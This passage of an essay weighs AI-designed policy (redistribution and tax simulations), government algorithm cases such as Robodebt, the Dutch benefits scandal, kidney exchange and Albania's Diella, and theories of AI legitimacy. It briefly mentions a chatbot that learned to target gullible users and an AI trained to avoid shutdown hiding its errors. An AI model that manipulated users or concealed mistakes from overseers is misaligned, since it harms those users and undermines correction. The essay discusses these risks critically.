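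To find a better rule, the researchers recorded how people contributed and voted in the game and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, they tested the rule on new people, added the results to their data and repeated the process.

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one. It mostly paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it penalised freeloading by giving almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. People can understand and argue about this rule without knowing how the system found it.

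In the tests, groups of four played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and then voted on which rule to use in a final round. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody had a reason to vote for the rule they liked less.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
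| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 63% |

The closest rival was the liberal egalitarian rule, which comes from political philosophy. The AI's rule won 64.5% of the vote against it when everyone started with 10 coins, but only 47% when the poorer players started with 2. The second result is too close to 50% to show which rule people preferred in the most unequal groups, where redistribution mattered most.

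The fourth rival shows why the human data were useful. The researchers trained a rule in the same way, but with simulated players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitations of people. When starting amounts were unequal, this rule paid almost everything to the three poorer players. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less than under the first AI rule. When starting amounts were equal, the two rules were about equally popular.

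To find out whether people could do better, the researchers had 61 former players practise for about an hour and then divide the fund themselves, earning £2 for each vote they won. Unlike the AI's rule, these referees could remember how players had behaved in earlier rounds. But they gave poorer players too little for making large sacrifices, and 63% of the players preferred the AI. This is weak evidence that AI can design better policies than people, because the referees were amateurs, whereas the AI had learned from thousands of games, and the comparison covered only groups in which the poorer players started with 4 coins.

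### What a vote shows about fairness

The method relieves AI researchers of only part of the burden of choosing an objective for each problem, although Koster and colleagues say it relieves them of that burden. Koster and colleagues didn't have to decide how much equality was worth, but they did decide that the rule with the most votes should win, that every vote should count equally, and that the wealth to be shared was the common fund and not the coins people kept.

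A rule can also win the most votes without increasing well-being or being fair. Suppose a new rule gives three players one extra coin each and takes six from the fourth. It could win 75% of the vote while making the group three coins poorer. Some people would still approve if the fourth player was rich, because the result would be more equal, but hardly anyone would call it fair if that player was already the poorest.

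The researchers acknowledge that their method could lead to a tyranny of the majority, in which most people use their votes to exploit the rest. They think the danger was smaller in their game because the poorer players were the majority, as people with lower incomes usually are. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective, similar to those in constitutions.

The game had another safeguard that many real minorities lack. If the richest player stopped contributing, everyone else would lose money, so a rule that exploited this player became unpopular even with the people it was meant to favour. People who need expensive medical care, or who belong to a small religion, can't punish a majority by withholding money from it. A system trained only to win votes would be under much less pressure to treat them well.

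A large majority therefore shows that most players liked what a rule did in that game, but not how badly the rule treated the others. To find that out, the manager would need to check each group's results separately. Somebody would also have to decide how much the majority could take from a minority.

### Larger simulations

Koster and colleagues were early contributors to what is now called deep mechanism design, which uses deep neural networks to find rules for auctions, taxes and shared resources. Later projects have simulated many more people. According to Rawat, TaxAI, a simulation that Mi and colleagues published in 2024, has up to 10,000 households that work, save and spend in an economy designed to resemble that of the US. Mi and colleagues compared seven learning methods with more conventional ways of choosing taxes, and all seven achieved higher welfare in the cases they tested.

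In 2025, Mi and colleagues used the same simulated economy to train a government alongside 1,000 households. Rawat reports that the resulting tax policy raised output per person to four times the level under Saez's formula and 19 times the level under the US tax rates of 2022. Those gains are hard to believe as a forecast, because changing tax rates would have to raise US output per person from more than $80,000 a year to over $1.5 million. More likely, the simulation exaggerates how much taxes affect production.

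Two other projects from 2025 used large language models. In *LLM Economist*, up to 100 simulated workers each have a description based on US census data, and a language model sets how much each one works. Another model proposes tax rates for the current federal brackets and revises them based on the results. *LLM Economist* reports higher total welfare than under Saez's formula, and further gains when the simulated workers hold regular votes. In *TaxAgent*, a language model adjusts taxes on a varied population of simulated households. The paper reports a better balance between equality and output than under Saez's formula, the US federal income tax or no tax at all.

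Language models make it easier to simulate people who differ in age, job and opinions. But a model simulating a nurse in Ohio draws mostly on what people have written about work and taxes, while a real nurse's decision about an extra shift might depend on childcare, tiredness or what her colleagues are doing. If the same model simulates both the workers and the government, both roles may also share the same errors about human behaviour. The government would then appear better at predicting how people behave than it is.

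### From simulated workers to citizens

Zheng and colleagues say their approach "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the simulated workers adapt whenever the tax changes. This is an advantage over a model that projects past behaviour forward. But the workers can adapt only with the actions and goals that the designers gave them. If the designers are wrong about what people care about, the model's predictions will still fail when the policy changes. The human players who blocked and trapped one another are a small example.

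Koster and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by imitating real people, so nobody had to write down what people want. But Tacchetti and colleagues, in a 2025 survey of deep mechanism design cited by Rawat, warn that such imitations can fail when people expect the system to model them. Rich citizens who wanted lower taxes could work less during a trial, much as Soviet managers held back output to keep their targets low. The online players had no reason to do this, because the system's next rule would apply to somebody else.

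The games were also very short. In the online tax game, a tax year lasted 30 seconds, and participants in the redistribution game finished within about half an hour. That left out training for another job, raising children, retiring and passing money on, which many arguments for and against redistribution concern. A tax might look harmless over ten rounds but discourage people from studying medicine. Similarly, children who won't pay taxes for another twenty years might have better lives because of a benefit that looks expensive now.

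In the redistribution game, the players also knew that they had received their coins by luck. People who believe they earned their wealth may be much less willing to share it, so the vote is weak evidence of whether they would support the same rule.

Testing a policy in simulated economies other than the one that produced it can make the results more reliable. Rawat describes a 2024 project in which Hinterlang and Taenzer trained an AI system to set interest rates in a model of the US economy based on data from 1987 to 2007. By the central bank's own criteria, it did more than 35% better than common rules for setting rates. When the researchers tried its rules in eleven other economic models, inflation and output were still steadier than under the standard rules. This is stronger evidence than repeated success within a single simulation, such as the planner's wins over two markets, but it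 doesn't show that the rules would work in reality, because the models could all be wrong in the same way.

Most of the simulations also prevent people from leaving. A skilled builder in the AI Economist can work less but can't move to another country, and in the redistribution game a program that made random choices replaced players who stopped responding. Rawat describes an exception called RICE-N, a simulation of climate negotiations in which regions can refuse to join a group that cuts emissions. Those that refuse face tariffs on their exports, and the group stayed together in the cases tested. If people in a tax simulation had a similar choice, the best rates might be quite different.

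Nobody in the tax or redistribution experiments with real people could rewrite the rules. The redistribution players chose between two rules but could not propose a third. In a real society, people who lost under the AI manager's policy would try to change the policy, the objective or the manager itself, and rich people would have more money to spend on the attempt. Zheng and colleagues recognised in 2020 that somebody could manipulate a larger version of their system to increase inequality and present the result as an AI's neutral findings.

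Both teams oppose using their results to govern people directly. Zheng and colleagues don't endorse the tax rates their planner found. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the AI Economist, presents its results as a proof of concept and advises against using its policies. Koster and colleagues say their work does not support "AI government". They want AI systems to help design policies while elected representatives keep control of carrying them out.

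## What government algorithms have done so far

Governments have used algorithms for years to decide who owes them money, whom to investigate for fraud and who gets help. Most of these systems apply fixed rules to cases (the second degree of delegation), so they are weak evidence about whether an AI system could choose good policies. They are better evidence about what happens when a system makes mistakes and how long people take to stop it.

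### Robodebt's arithmetic

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. Ministers set the goal of saving money. According to the overview from a later royal commission into the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt.

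Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total each employer had reported, often for a whole year. Robodebt spread this total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had told the benefits office.

Suppose Holly earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. To keep the example simple, suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

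| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Holly's real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | – | A$100 |

Over 13 fortnights, Holly appears to have received A$5,850 too much. The system adds a 10% penalty and she gets a demand for A$6,435, although every payment was lawful.

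Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, which few people on benefits have. Government data reported by The Conversation show that less than 3% of people on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year.

Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen because an overpayment seemed likely, and asked employers for details. By late 2016, Robodebt was sending 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to disprove the figures, and if they didn't reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt.

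The department knew from its trials that only about 40% of people would get in touch. Some had moved house, and the letters left out the compliance team's phone number to push people into replying online. People also had to account for income from up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

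### Why it took four years to stop

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that officials sent to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

By January 2017, newspapers had published many stories about false debts, and one reported a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the system. His office described how the system filled gaps with averaged tax data, but concluded that the debts were accurate based on the available information. Ministers then cited the office's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

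Officials had misled him. In *Operation Myrtleford*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that one senior official had done so intentionally, and that another had misled colleagues in a different department who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because the evidence admissible in a criminal court was too weak.

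People could also appeal to a tribunal, and some won because averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so people who appealed later might not learn that others had won.

Two court cases in 2019 finally forced the government to get advice from its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who said that averaging could not establish a debt without other evidence. The government settled the second case and stopped the practice that November.

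According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The royal commission's figures are slightly lower. The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement of a further A$112 million. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

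The royal commission, which could compel people to hand over documents, then uncovered new evidence. In June 2026, another judge approved a second settlement, with A$475 million in compensation, over a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had hoped for.

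Robodebt used simple division, and a capable AI system would probably have noticed that people's incomes vary, so defenders of an AI manager can call the scheme a human failure. But ministers had asked for savings, and wrongful debts that people paid counted towards the savings just as genuine ones did. A more capable system with the same goal might have learned who was least likely to object, much as the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to recognise gullible users.

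The agency that ran Robodebt also used a related method called income apportionment. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes how this method spread people's earnings over two or more benefit fortnights in cases where the law did not permit it.

### The Dutch benefits scandal and SyRI

Australia's Robodebt system automatically assessed people as owing money. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped choose whom officials would investigate, but the officials caused most of the harm.

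The Dutch tax office pays part of parents' childcare costs, and politicians wanted it to be tough on fraud. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that from 2012 the office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form wrongly or paid too little of their share of the cost. It also regarded dual nationality as suspicious and stopped payments without giving reasons.

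The tax office also used a model that gave each application a risk score, and staff checked those with high scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these staff could not see why an application had received a high score.

The penalties were far out of proportion to the mistakes. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000, of which the state paid €8,000. If the parents paid only €1,800 of their €2,000 share, the tax office could demand the whole €8,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, so for years parents who appealed usually lost.

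Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected families from their homes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It isn't clear how many of those removals the false accusations caused. The tax office also admitted subjecting 11,000 people to extra checks.

A lawyer for some of the parents, a few MPs and several journalists spent years getting the facts out of the tax office. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), then concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part (reported by DutchNews.nl, 2020). The government resigned in January 2021, after promising each family at least €30,000 (DutchNews.nl, *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal*, 2021).

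The compensation scheme also made mistakes, this time at taxpayers' expense. The newspaper NRC, citing insiders and internal documents, reported that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million.

Another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), was challenged in court much sooner. It combined government records, such as those on work, tax, housing and debts, to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Officials used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The government refused to reveal the indicators or how the model weighed them, saying fraudsters would exploit the information.

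Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and didn't rule out such technology. It objected that neither the people affected nor a judge could check how the system worked, or whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants. The claimants therefore didn't have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone.

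### Kidneys and school places

Some public algorithms have worked well. One kind finds kidneys for patients whose relatives want to donate but can't because their blood groups or antibodies don't match. Two such patient-donor pairs can sometimes swap donors. In 2004 the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a method for organising these exchanges, and they worked with surgeons to set up a programme in New England. Many countries now have similar programmes.

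Doctors and health services set the goal, which is roughly to achieve as many good transplants as possible. Suppose there are four patient-donor pairs, and the first can swap with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth. If a coordinator starts by matching the second and third pairs, the first and fourth have nobody to swap with, and only two patients get a kidney. An algorithm that compares all the combinations will match the first pair with the second and the third with the fourth, so all four patients get one.

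Kidney exchange suits an algorithm unusually well. Most countries ban the sale of kidneys, so the algorithm doesn't replace a market. The main facts it uses come from blood tests, which are hard to fake. Doctors test each match again before surgery, and any donor or patient can refuse. A national pool has only hundreds of donor-patient pairs at a time, far fewer than the millions of products in an economy.

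Values and incentives still cause some trouble. Patients with many antibodies are hard to match, and a programme that only maximised the number of transplants could leave them waiting, so many programmes give them extra priority. Hospitals can also arrange easy swaps themselves and send only the hard-to-match pairs to the national pool, which lowers the total number of transplants.

Until 2005, Boston assigned school places by first filling each school with children whose parents had ranked it first. A family that honestly ranked a popular school first could miss out there and then find its second choice already full. Some parents met to share tactics, while others ranked the schools honestly and lost out. Economists could work out the problem from the rule because the city had published it.

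Boston replaced its method of assigning children to schools with one called deferred acceptance. Each school offers its places provisionally, so a child rejected by their first choice can compete for their second as if they had listed it first. Families therefore do best by listing their true preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, provided that each family cares only about its own child's place. But the method can't create more good schools, and officials still have to decide which children get priority.

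### Cash aid in Togo

When the pandemic hit in 2020, Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people but had no register of household incomes, so the algorithm had to choose recipients with very little information. For part of the programme, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a research team that included Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock, who also worked on the Kenyan experiment.

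The team surveyed a sample of people about what they consumed and trained a model to predict consumption from phone use. The model then estimated other subscribers' consumption, and the government paid registered subscribers in the poorest areas whose estimated consumption was lowest.

The researchers judged the method mainly by its exclusion errors, meaning poor people the programme missed. They reported in *Nature* in 2022 that it made 4% to 21% fewer of these errors than the geographic methods the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest districts. If one of those methods missed 60 of every 100 poor people, a 21% reduction would mean still missing about 47.

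People without a SIM card could not sign up for the aid. The researchers estimated that the phone method made 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than methods using a full register of households. But Togo had no such register, and compiling one during a pandemic would have been slow. The phone method was therefore a reasonable choice in an emergency, but it didn't justify putting off a register afterwards.

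The team also ran a randomised trial of the payments. In a survey, people who had received the money reported better food security and mental health, but the researchers could not detect these benefits in phone data. Phone data had helped to identify who was poor, but an AI manager would also need to know whether people's lives had improved.

### Albania's Diella

Albania's Diella started in early 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people get official documents online. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that it would manage and award all public tenders, and said this would make them completely free of corruption (Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*).

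Diella's actual powers seem to be much smaller. Rama has also said that Diella only processes data quickly and supplies answers, and that his government is not giving it responsibility for governing or for final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*. By that description, Diella works at the first degree of delegation.

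Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional because Albanian ministers must be eligible to sit in parliament. The president's decree partly avoided this problem by making Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human is legally accountable for it. Opposition members also asked whom the police would arrest if Diella helped commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

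The avatar's speech to parliament included the claim that, unlike humans, it had no relatives to favour and no friends to reward with contracts. This is the standard argument that a machine would be impartial. Anti-corruption prosecutors later put the director of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, and her deputy under house arrest. They and six others face accusations that include rigging public tenders and kidnapping and intimidating a businessman to make him withdraw from one. These are allegations about the agency's dealings, not Diella's software, but they illustrate the argument's weakness, because people with a motive to manipulate the system would have been well placed to do so.

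Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, has sued the government. She had agreed to appear as the online assistant, not as a minister. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported in March that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had let the main case continue.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no public evaluation of whether Albanian tenders have had more bidders, lower prices or less corruption since Diella's appointment. Such a study would be possible, because tenders leave records of who bid, how much they bid and who won.

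### What separated the successes from the failures

| System | Who set the goal | What the algorithm decided | What a mistake could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers seeking savings | Whether a person owed money, and how much | A demand for money the person didn't owe |
| Dutch risk model | Politicians and officials fighting fraud | Whose claim staff checked | An investigation, then possibly a ruinous bill |
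| SyRI | Politicians and officials fighting fraud | Whom to flag as a fraud risk | An investigation |
| Kidney exchange | Doctors and health services | Which pairs should swap | A missed transplant |
| Boston schools | The city's school authorities | Which school each child got | A worse school place |
| Togo's aid | The government | Who received cash | No cash for a poor family |

Agreement about the goal explains more of the difference than narrowness does, because Robodebt's goal was as narrow as any. Patients, donors and surgeons all want more transplants, and few people would object to sending emergency aid to the poorest. Most people also want the state to recover genuine overpayments, but Robodebt's designers were under pressure to produce a sum they had promised before anyone knew how much people owed.

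The right to appeal was not enough either. Australians could go to a tribunal, but the department ignored the implications of its rulings for other cases. Dutch parents could go to court, but the judges upheld the tax office's harsh reading of the law. Courts worked better when they examined the whole system, as they did with SyRI and eventually Robodebt. It also helped when people could see the rule, as Boston's parents could. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the system had calculated the debt.

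The systems that worked mostly offered people something, while those that did harm accused people or took money from them. A family that Togo's programme missed was no worse off than without it, but Holly would have been worse off. The successes may also look better than they were, because people who receive a false debt notice have a reason to complain and a document to show a journalist, while a poor family that never hears about a payment has neither.

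Six cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially as several tend to occur together. They are also not a random sample, because inquiries usually follow scandals and researchers are drawn to impressive projects, while thousands of ordinary government systems get little attention. Researchers who helped design the matching and aid systems also produced much of the evidence in their favour. Comparing these cases with a debt-recovery system that has clear notices and binding test cases would show whether good appeals can make up for the risks of taking money from people.

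An AI manager for a whole society would lack most of the conditions that the successful systems had. Its goal would be broad and disputed, and it would have to collect taxes as well as hand out benefits. People could not refuse its decisions the way a donor can decline a match. In Australia and the Netherlands, the facts became public because courts, parliaments and journalists were independent of the agency that ran the system. An AI manager that set the national budget would also decide how much funding the courts and inspectors received.

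## Whether an AI manager could have the right to rule

A successful AI manager would be harder to judge than Robodebt, which was easy to condemn because it demanded money that people didn't owe. Suppose it had measured well-being accurately, weighed people's interests fairly and produced better results for twenty years than any elected government would have. The AI manager might still lack legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others.

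For example, suppose the manager orders Ivan to sell his farm to make way for a reservoir. If it has the right to rule, officials are permitted to force him to sell, and he has a duty to comply even if he thinks the reservoir is a mistake. If it has no such right, the order itself doesn't give him a duty to sell, though the reservoir may still be a good idea and he may have other reasons to sell, such as the town's need for water.

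### Whether the best ruler should rule

According to instrumental theories of legitimacy, a government's right to rule depends on its results. The philosopher Richard Arneson defends a strong version, in which people should live under whichever system would best protect their rights and interests in the long run. He points out that a vote is a small share of power over other people. He thinks nobody has a basic right to such power, and that, like a parent's power over a child, it is justified only by how well it serves the people subject to it. Arneson supports democracy because he thinks it does better than the alternatives in modern conditions. If an AI manager did better than democracy, his theory would imply that people should live under the AI manager instead.

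Procedural theories hold that legitimacy depends at least partly on how a government makes decisions. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

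Estlund debated this online with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more political power. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund argued that even if economists did know best, their expertise would not justify power over everyone, because some reasonable citizens could doubt it. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfying answer than "because there are more of us". In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund conceded that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate. But he thought that citizens, leaving aside the crazy or vicious, had to be able to generally accept their claim to power.

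Caplan called this close to circular. He has a point, because democracy would win by definition if Estlund counted as reasonable only those who already doubted experts. But people could disagree about an AI manager's record for ordinary reasons. A religious citizen who was neither crazy nor vicious could accept all the manager's figures on health and life satisfaction and still deny that people's lives had gone better, if far fewer of them now practised her faith.

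*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* explains that the philosopher Jason Brennan tried to avoid the fallacy of treating expertise as enough to justify power over others. He argues instead that ignorant or irrational people should not have such power, just as an ignorant jury should not decide a murder trial. This argument gives little support to rule by an AI manager. Competent voters would keep their claim to govern even if a machine were better at it, as a competent surgeon keeps her licence even when a better one exists.

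The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a more promising argument for basing authority on expertise. He thought an authority was legitimate if obeying it helped people do what they already had good reason to do. A diver who follows a decompression table is safer than one who trusts her own judgement, but the diver also needs good grounds for trusting the table. In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff argues that citizens who disagree deeply will often find it no easier to follow an expert reliably than to work out the right policy themselves. Even citizens who have reason to obey an expert may not all have reason to obey the same one. If Catholics and hedonists would each do better by following a different AI system, neither system would have authority over the whole country.

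### A kind ruler whom nobody can remove

These theories disagree about a ruler who is good at the job but permanent. Suppose a president called Marta has governed a small country for thirty years. She is kind, competent and honest, and no rival would have done better. But she controls the army and the courts, and nobody can overrule or remove her.

Arneson could object that the ruler might change. If she had a 2% chance of becoming a tyrant each year, the chance of tyranny within thirty years would be about 45%, so her subjects would have good reason to want a way to remove her. But this objection concerns bad results, and it would no longer apply if everyone could be certain that she would stay good.

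The philosopher Thomas Christiano would still object. He thinks a government must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. People disagree about what is fair, and each tends to favour arrangements that suit people like them. If Marta settles every disagreement by her own judgement, she puts it above everyone else's, however hard she tries to be fair. An equal vote lets people see that their judgement counts as much as anyone's. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that citizens might not know whether a far more capable AI was treating them as equals, even if it was.

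Philip Pettit's objection concerns freedom. He defines domination as being subject to a power that can interfere in your life at will, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. Marta's subjects are in a similar position. To be free in Pettit's sense, they would need an equal share in controlling the people in power and ways to challenge individual decisions.

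An AI manager might be safer than Marta if its developers could make it unable to abuse people. If the guarantee worked, it would protect citizens as a constitution does, rather than leaving them dependent on the manager's goodwill. But their protection would also depend on who could change the guarantee. If the developers could change it with an update, they would dominate the citizens. If nobody could change it, the citizens would be safe from the abuses the developers had foreseen but unable to correct anything else.

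Pettit's argument doesn't show that freedom from domination is worth any sacrifice. Suppose an elected government in Marta's country would run hospitals worse than she does, and a thousand more children would die each year. Some people would tolerate Marta while denying that she had a right to rule. They could obey her vaccination laws because the laws saved lives, and still want her to hold an election. If voters could remove her, she would be much closer to an ordinary head of government, and the objections from equality and domination would be much weaker.

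### Who would answer for the decisions

Accountability is a ruler's duty to explain its decisions to people who can sanction or remove it. Rost, following the scholar Mark Bovens, divides accountability into openness, a duty to justify decisions to a suitable forum, and the possibility of sanctions. Removal is a kind of sanction, but it deserves separate mention because it also protects people from the ruler's future mistakes.

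Suppose an AI manager closes a town's maternity ward to pay for cancer screening, and three babies die on the longer journey to the next hospital. The manager could explain its decision clearly, perhaps by showing that the screening saved thirty lives, but the explanation may not describe the process that produced the decision. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* suggests that critics may overestimate this problem, since many systems use simple methods such as decision trees, and researchers have ways to explain individual results from complex ones. That is more reassuring for a benefits calculator than for a system that plans a whole health service. The parents might also ask why the manager weighed the risks to babies and cancer patients as it did, and an accurate account of its calculations would not justify the weights.

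The explanation also has to go to someone who can test it. A court or parliamentary committee would need the system's records, but these may belong to the company that supplied it. *The contractual vacuum*, a 2026 paper on how governments buy AI, warns that the public authority remains formally responsible while suppliers hold the facts a court needs. It cites a case where the UK Court of Appeal ruled against a police force that used facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret.

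Sanctions would be awkward to apply to the manager itself. Developers could retrain it or reduce its powers, which might prevent another mistake, but we have no good reason to think this would punish the system as prison punishes a person. Training it to avoid being shut down might even teach it to hide its errors. Sanctions therefore have to fall on people, and people have many ways to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* recalls four obstacles that Helen Nissenbaum identified in the 1990s:

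- Many people contribute to a system, so responsibility is spread thinly.
- People treat bugs as inevitable.
- They blame the computer.
- Developers refuse to answer for their products.

In the maternity case, the ministry could blame the developer, which could blame the hospital's data.

| | The AI system | Its developers | The officials who run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Can give reasons, but they may not match how it decided | Can explain how they trained and tested it | Can explain the goal and why they followed its advice |
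| A forum that judges | Investigators can test it | A court can demand documents and testimony | Parliament and the courts can question them |
| Sanction | Retraining or restriction, which may not punish it | Fines and damages | Dismissal or prosecution |
| Removal | People can switch it off if they have a replacement | The government can end the contract | Voters can elect someone else |

So people could answer for much of what the manager did if the law required them to. Removal is the hardest requirement to meet. Voters could dismiss the health minister, but the ward would stay closed if her successor kept the same system with the same goal. At the third degree of delegation, somebody can at least answer for the goal, but at the fourth the system chooses its own goal, and officials could answer only for installing the system and keeping it running.

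### Sætra's defence of an AI technocracy

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagines a society that has found a "magical decision box". Nobody knows where it came from or how it works. But when people give it a goal, it produces better policies than human experts do, and rigorous tests have so far found no major errors.

His argument for using such a machine has three premises: politics should first settle a society's basic values, governments should then adopt the policies that serve those values best, and AI is better than people at finding such policies in some complex areas. He doesn't think the last premise is true yet, and asks only what would follow if it were. People would still choose the goal, so his technocracy is at the third degree of delegation. He calls this defence shallow partly because it leaves out problems such as bias and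 loss of liberty. He then considers five objections.

One objection to AI technocracy is that people need politics to live well. Sætra replies that most citizens take little part in politics now, and that even Aristotle, who called humans political animals, can be read as ranking the philosopher's life above the statesman's. He thinks an AI technocracy might increase participation, because debates about basic values are easier to join than debates about technical policy.

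This depends on separating values from technical questions, which is difficult even in his example of an AI that sets speed limits to keep traffic moving and reduce deaths. Somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one life saved. Voters who decide this are setting transport policy, but leaving it to the AI means letting it choose values. A health service involves thousands of such decisions, and few citizens would have time to vote on them all.

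The objection about legitimacy is that people won't accept a government they have no part in. Sætra replies that under an AI technocracy everyone would be equally free to debate values and equally excluded from making policy. But the subjects of an absolute monarch are also equal to one another, and the people who ran the AI would not be excluded in the same way. His better reply is that citizens could help design the system. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped build an algorithm for distributing donated food. The algorithm made deliveries more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer.

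Sætra considers the objection that machines lack morality and so should not make decisions affecting people's well-being. He replies that such a rule would ban driverless cars and even brake assistance, and that a machine that cannot be moral cannot be corrupt either. These are good replies to a rule that broad, but a narrower rule that only people should make binding decisions about how others live would allow brake assistance and still rule out an AI manager.

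He answers the transparency objection by comparing the machine with human experts. Politicians don't follow all of an economist's reasoning, but they can judge a tax by its effects. He also argues that a system with nothing hidden is transparent by definition, even if we struggle to understand it. Danaher had already rejected the comparison with current government, arguing that an existing problem doesn't justify making it worse. Results can also be hard to judge. A pension reform may take forty years to show whether it worked, and a country that has adopted it can't see what would have happened otherwise.

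The last objection is that nobody would be clearly responsible for the machine's decisions. Sætra suggests making its producers legally liable or setting up a human council to control it. His final defence also requires that people keep democratic control of society's basic goals, that somebody watch for bias and unintended effects, and that there be a backup if the system fails or people want to use it less. He points out that many machine learning models worked poorly during the pandemic because they had been trained on normal behaviour.

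These conditions make the proposal very different from Marta's presidency. Sætra also relies heavily on them to answer the objections, so his argument gives little support to a manager that nobody could overrule. He has since sounded more cautious. In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, he sees some hope in AI but also serious dangers, and in Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he advises against going "all out" on technocracy.

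### Whether opacity makes algorithmic rule illegitimate

Danaher distinguishes two complaints, hiddenness and opacity, that Sætra's reply about transparency treats as one. Hiddenness means that officials collect and use people's data without their knowledge or consent. Opacity means that people can't follow the reasoning behind a decision. A government could publish every number inside a neural network and so hide nothing, but citizens would still not understand why the network had closed their maternity ward.

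Danaher argues that opacity threatens legitimacy because people can't take a meaningful part in decisions they can't understand. He calls this the threat of algocracy. It can grow one decision at a time, without a fixed group of experts taking over, whenever officials prefer an algorithm because it gives better answers. He thinks resisting such systems would mean giving up real benefits. He also doubts that people could keep up with the systems by reviewing their decisions or by using technology to improve their own thinking.

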